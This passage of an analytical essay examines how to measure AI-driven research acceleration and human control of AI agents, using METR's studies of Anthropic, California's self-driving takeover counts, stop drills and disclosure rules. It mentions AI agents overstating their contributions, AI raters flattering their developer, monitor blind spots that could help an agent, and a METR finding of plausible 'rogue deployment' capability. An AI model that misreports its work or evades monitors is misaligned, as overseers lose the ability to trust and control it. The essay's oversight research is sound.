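Respondents could also have guessed the expected answer from the wording. The survey's title referred to "ASL 4", the level at which Anthropic's policy requires stricter safeguards, and its opening lines said it was a main input for ruling that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR rates the framing, the follow-up and the small sample as minor issues. It considers two other issues significant. One is the missing low-probability answers. The other is that people may not be able to judge AI's effect on their own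 work accurately, a doubt METR bases on its earlier experiments with programmers.

METR's other significant objections concern the construct, so a larger sample wouldn't have resolved them. The survey was about replacing a researcher completely, but AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before that, for instance if it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic also used AI research as an early proxy for automation in every other dangerous field, which METR finds plausible but says needs an argument.

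METR still agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of its own tests and because months of public use produced no credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. So Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its survey was weak evidence for it. METR recommends that the survey use neutral wording, include more respondents, report how long each had used the model, and either let them enter any percentage or offer an option such as "<1% chance". It would also like measures that don't depend on opinion, such as spending on AI research and improvements in the efficiency of algorithms.

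### California's count of takeovers

Some indicators fail even though they count real events. Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements, in which a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. Each disengagement is a human override, so the number of miles driven per disengagement seems to show how well a car drives without human help.

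The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They leave out simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, and cars operating under a deployment permit, the stage after testing. If a company moves its easiest routes to a deployment permit, its remaining test miles will be harder, and its record may get worse even as its cars improve. The DMV says the reports aren't designed for comparing companies.

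The number of disengagements is also ambiguous, because it depends on when drivers are told to take over as well as on how often the system fails. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 100 times, 5 of them because the system had failed. The second tells its drivers to wait, and they take over 20 times, 10 of them because of a failure. The second company has one-fifth as many disengagements, although its system failed twice as often.

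California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the state stopped requiring companies to report precautionary and routine takeovers because a count that included them gave no meaningful insight into safety. The state adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). They require companies to report a takeover only if a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. Stakeholders had proposed this narrower measure during the consultation, partly to avoid the work of reporting harmless events.

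The narrower count should be a better measure of how reliable the cars are, but somebody has to decide why each driver took over, and a company could classify a doubtful case as precaution. Some other measures the state proposed in February leave less room for interpretation. They include crashes, driverless cars that get stuck, and hard braking, which the proposal defines as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

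Neither the old count nor the new one measures human control very well. A driver who takes over before anything has failed is exercising control, but the new rules exclude that case. The old count included it, but a high count could mean either an alert driver or a bad car. A measure of control would need to be the share of necessary takeovers that the driver made in time. Tests on tracks or in simulators could provide this figure, because the experimenters would know when a takeover was necessary.

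### AI systems that rate their own developer

A company that wants to score thousands of tasks will probably use an AI, as Anthropic did when it had Claude assign the levels for its R&D Automation Index. At five minutes per task, a person would need about 1,250 hours to rate Anthropic's roughly 15,000 sampled tasks.

An AI rater that estimates the share of AI-led work depends on records that other AI agents partly wrote. If an agent overstates its contribution, a rater from the same model family may believe it. Asking ten copies of the rater doesn't help much, since they can all make the same mistake and agree almost perfectly. The rater could also flatter its developer, but it is unclear which answer would do so, because a high share makes the model look capable and a low share makes the company look firmly in charge.

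People can check a random sample of 300 tasks, which would take 25 hours at the same speed. Suppose the human raters, who haven't seen the AI's ratings, agree with it on 240 of them. The agreement rate is then 80%, give or take about five percentage points. The direction of the 60 disagreements matters more. If the AI gave a higher level in 50 of them and a lower one in 10, it systematically rates AI's role higher than people do, and the published share at AL4 is probably too high by human standards. A model from a competing developer could also rate the sample, although models trained on similar text may share some biases.

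A change of rater can also look like a change in the work. Suppose an AI rates 20 of 100 tasks at AL4 in January, and a newer model rates 32 of 100 different tasks at AL4 in July. When the newer model rates January's tasks again, it puts 26 of them at AL4, so half of the apparent 12-percentage-point rise came from the new rater. To catch this, a company needs to keep a fixed set of old tasks with their records and have every new rater score them before it scores anything else.

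### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator may stop working once bonuses, permits or reputations depend on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a company must have people approve 95% of its agents' actions, it can hire more reviewers or let existing ones click through approvals faster. If a low incident rate earns the company more freedom, it has less reason to look for incidents. Gaming the number of self-driving car disengagements could be dangerous as well as misleading, because the easiest way to lower it is to tell drivers to wait longer before they take over.

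Tests of the models themselves have the same weakness. Chan and colleagues warn that training models on evaluations of misbehaviour would make those evaluations less informative. They also expect companies to publish strong results voluntarily, while weak results could go unreported.

The formula for combining scores affects how companies are likely to game the index. In the example with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, raising any one of them by 0.1 adds 0.025 to the arithmetic mean. A company that wants a better mean will therefore improve whichever part is easiest to improve, probably one that already works. With the geometric mean, raising the weak score to 0.2 lifts the total from 0.52 to 0.62, while raising a strong one to 1.0 lifts it only to 0.53. The minimum rises only if the weakest part improves. The OECD makes the same point about countries, which have more reason to address their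 weaknesses under a geometric mean but would prefer an arithmetic one if their scores are low.

A company that runs more stop drills because an index counts successful drills may become better at stopping its agents. But an indicator can sometimes improve without control improving, and pairing indicators makes this harder. For example, an index can report approval coverage next to the share of planted faults that reviewers catch. Reviewers who click through approvals faster raise the first figure but probably lower the second. An incident rate can also improve without better control, so it needs to be reported with the permission list and the detection rate from exercises.

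Surprise helps in exercises as well as in stop drills. The scoring rules should be public, but the organisers should keep the specific faults secret until the exercise is over and replace them afterwards. Otherwise a team could train its reviewers, or its AI reviewer, to recognise the twenty faults in last year's test and score perfectly while missing most others.

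## Who reports the figures and who checks them

Most of the figures needed for an index of control come from AI companies' own records. An outsider can test whether a released model obeys a request to stop, but can't look up how long the company's last stop drill took, which systems its agents can access, or how many planted faults its reviewers missed. Unless a law or contract gives someone else the right to ask, the company decides whether to collect this data and who sees it.

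Chan and colleagues recommend that companies and independent organisations start tracking the paper's metrics and that governments support the work. They would keep the most sensitive answers confidential, such as those to their survey of high-stakes decisions.

### What could leave the company

Some secrecy is justified. A list of the harmful actions that a monitor tends to miss would help an attacker, and perhaps also an AI agent that came across it. Review records can embarrass individual employees, and a competitor could learn a lot from the reasons for launching a training run. But these objections apply mainly to details, and a company could publish many totals without giving much away. One possible division is:

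| Indicator | Could be public | Better shared in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which kinds of action need a person's approval | The names of systems and the exceptions for particular teams |
| Review | Share of planted faults caught, with the number planted | The faults themselves, and the kinds that reviewers miss |
| Stopping | Slowest drill, and share of drills over the time limit | How the company cuts off its agents |
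| Understanding | Share of comprehension audits passed | The auditors' questions and the research they covered |
| High-stakes decisions | Totals for the industry | Each company's answers |
| Shutdown compliance of released models | Everything, since outsiders can run the test | Results for unreleased models |

An industry total hides a company's figure only if enough companies contribute. If two contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

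An auditor can also check a public total against private records. If a company reports that 2 of its 30 stop drills exceeded the limit, the auditor can read all 30 logs, look for drills the company left out, and confirm the figure without publishing anything else.

### Estimates from outside

Outsiders have made some progress in estimating how fast AI companies work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, he applied several economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with this estimate, and the true figure is lower if agents write longer code than people do for the same job. The estimate also depends on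 a number that Anthropic chose to publish.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration without needing companies' internal figures. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. But this method can't detect progress in models that companies haven't released.

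Outsiders can do much less to check figures on control. They can test released models and count the reviews in public code, and they sometimes notice an attack, as Hugging Face did. But they can't learn from any of this whether an employee at an AI company read a change before approving it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over that period, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR published the results on 5 November.

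Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms, headcount, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and internal documents. METR also held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether in a few cases.

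METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, though they disagreed among themselves.

The main measurement behind the conclusion uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

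acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, it would now be rising by 19.

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. That last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

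Inside access raised the estimate. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these models finished training between July and October.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's speed has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the company would have reached 1.2 without it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% is a judgement, and no experiment compared Anthropic with and without its AI tools.

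Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal Slack polls in which users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. An engineer who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for a training run to finish.

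METR might have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to verify and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It might also have underestimated the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to continued progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this finding, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

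### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. In return for accepting redactions, METR kept the right to disclose that they had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

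Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a longer explanation, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give others a roadmap and worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said he thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off.

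The roadmap argument is reasonable, since a training method that doubles one company's speed could do the same for its competitors. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping the method secret, and outsiders can't tell which redactions served which purpose.

Keeping this evidence hidden does more harm because it is unclear. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. A second team might therefore look at the same data and settle on 1.4 instead of 2. For now, the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free tokens and access to their models, and it will need their cooperation again for its next study.

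Showing the full report to a second evaluator, bound to the same secrecy, could reduce this reliance without making the evidence public. The second evaluator would publish only whether they agreed. thezvi supports a more forceful version, in which the US Congress would subpoena the material.

An August report from Anthropic shows why access to unpublished evidence matters. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private版 version implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

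The public statement may have been accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers couldn't have known how close the estimate was to 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

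METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, is more cautious. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The published figures don't settle the question, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of two, and METR's baseline may differ from the policy's.

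McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands in relation to the policy. The analysis would be easier to check if it gave the estimate with its full range and listed every alternative calculation, including those with results above two.

### What the same access would need to measure control

METR's study measured pace. The Indian Express writes that human researchers remain in control of the process, but the evidence is that AI mostly assisted people and made few fully autonomous contributions. This doesn't establish control, because researchers who use AI as an assistant may examine its suggestions closely or accept nearly all of them.

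Some of the data METR received, such as headcount, the volume of code changes and spending on agents, would be useful for studying control. To measure control itself, an evaluator would also need:

- the permission lists, together with the agents' passwords and activity logs
- original drafts of the company's important decisions, and the options that people or AI rejected along the way
- the monitors' records, including a random sample of actions they allowed
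- the names of the people who approved particular pieces of work, so that auditors can question them without much notice.

Even all of this would leave out the most important measurements of review and stopping, which require an experiment. METR's evaluators mostly studied existing records. An evaluator of control would need permission to plant faults in real work and to order a stop without warning the people on duty. A company has more reason to refuse this than access to a database, since a stop at a bad moment can ruin an expensive training run. The evaluator could begin with copies of the company's systems and agree with the company on limits for testing the live ones.

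The work would be feasible. About 100 planted faults are enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that reviewers catch. The pilot of comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would take about as much work as METR's whole study.

This kind of access has precedents. METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 project in which METR tried to defeat the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. In February and March, METR also studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, with access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

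That earlier study is also encouraging about secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Two studies don't prove a rule, but there is good reason to expect companies to redact less when the subject is control. Anthropic's argument about a roadmap hardly applies to a figure such as the slowest time in a stop drill, which wouldn't help a competitor train a better model. Weak results would still be embarrassing, and details of a monitor's blind spots would still need protection.

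Evaluators may also need access quickly. In July 2026, METR proposed terms for outside investigations of incidents in which an AI agent acts against people's intentions. The terms cover the questions to answer, the access required and how to share the findings. If a company agreed to such terms beforehand, it would not have to negotiate over the logs while trying to limit the damage to its reputation.

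### What companies have to reveal

METR was able to study Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Several other arrangements could make outside checks more regular, but they differ in what a company must reveal and to whom.

*Embedded evaluators.* Anthropic has committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. McCandlish describes this as separate from METR's study, which began earlier, but calls the study a good illustration of why such evaluators are useful. An evaluator who stays could watch for changes from month to month and see how people respond to an incident as it happens. No law requires the arrangement, so what the evaluator learns about control depends on its terms, most importantly whether evaluators can open logs without asking, whether they can run unannounced tests, and whether the company can dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. They should at least have METR's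 right to disclose that the company has redacted something important.

*The White House accord.* In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The agreement is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it creates no legal duty to disclose anything about control. It could still have some effect inside a company, because a board committee that receives an auditor's report on failed stop drills can order repairs even if the public never sees it.

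Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If auditors judge a company against its own safety policy, a company with a vague policy can pass easily. The audits would reveal much more about control if auditors had to report measured results, such as the share of planted faults that reviewers caught.

An annual audit could also be badly out of date before the next one begins, judging by how fast Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rose between February and August 2026. The first audits will come in 2028, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March of that year.

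*Anthropic's share offering.* A company that sells shares to the US public has to file a prospectus, and investors can sue if important statements in it turn out to be false or misleading. This gives the company a stronger incentive to be accurate than it has in a blog post. Cotra quotes the prospectus Anthropic filed in early November, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A prospectus has to cover risks to investors, but it doesn't have to state how many of an agent's actions anyone reviewed.

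Of these arrangements, the EU's AI Act gives an outside body the clearest right to demand information. Article 91 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over the documentation the Act prescribes and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A provider that refuses or sends misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

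The answers go to the Commission, which must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little from them. The Act also exempts much research and development done before a model reaches the market. It is therefore unclear how much the Commission could ask about agents that a company uses only internally, including the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate.

The Act doesn't list indicators of control that every provider must report. The Commission would have to ask for specific records, such as the logs of a company's stop drills, and those logs wouldn't exist if the company had never run a drill.
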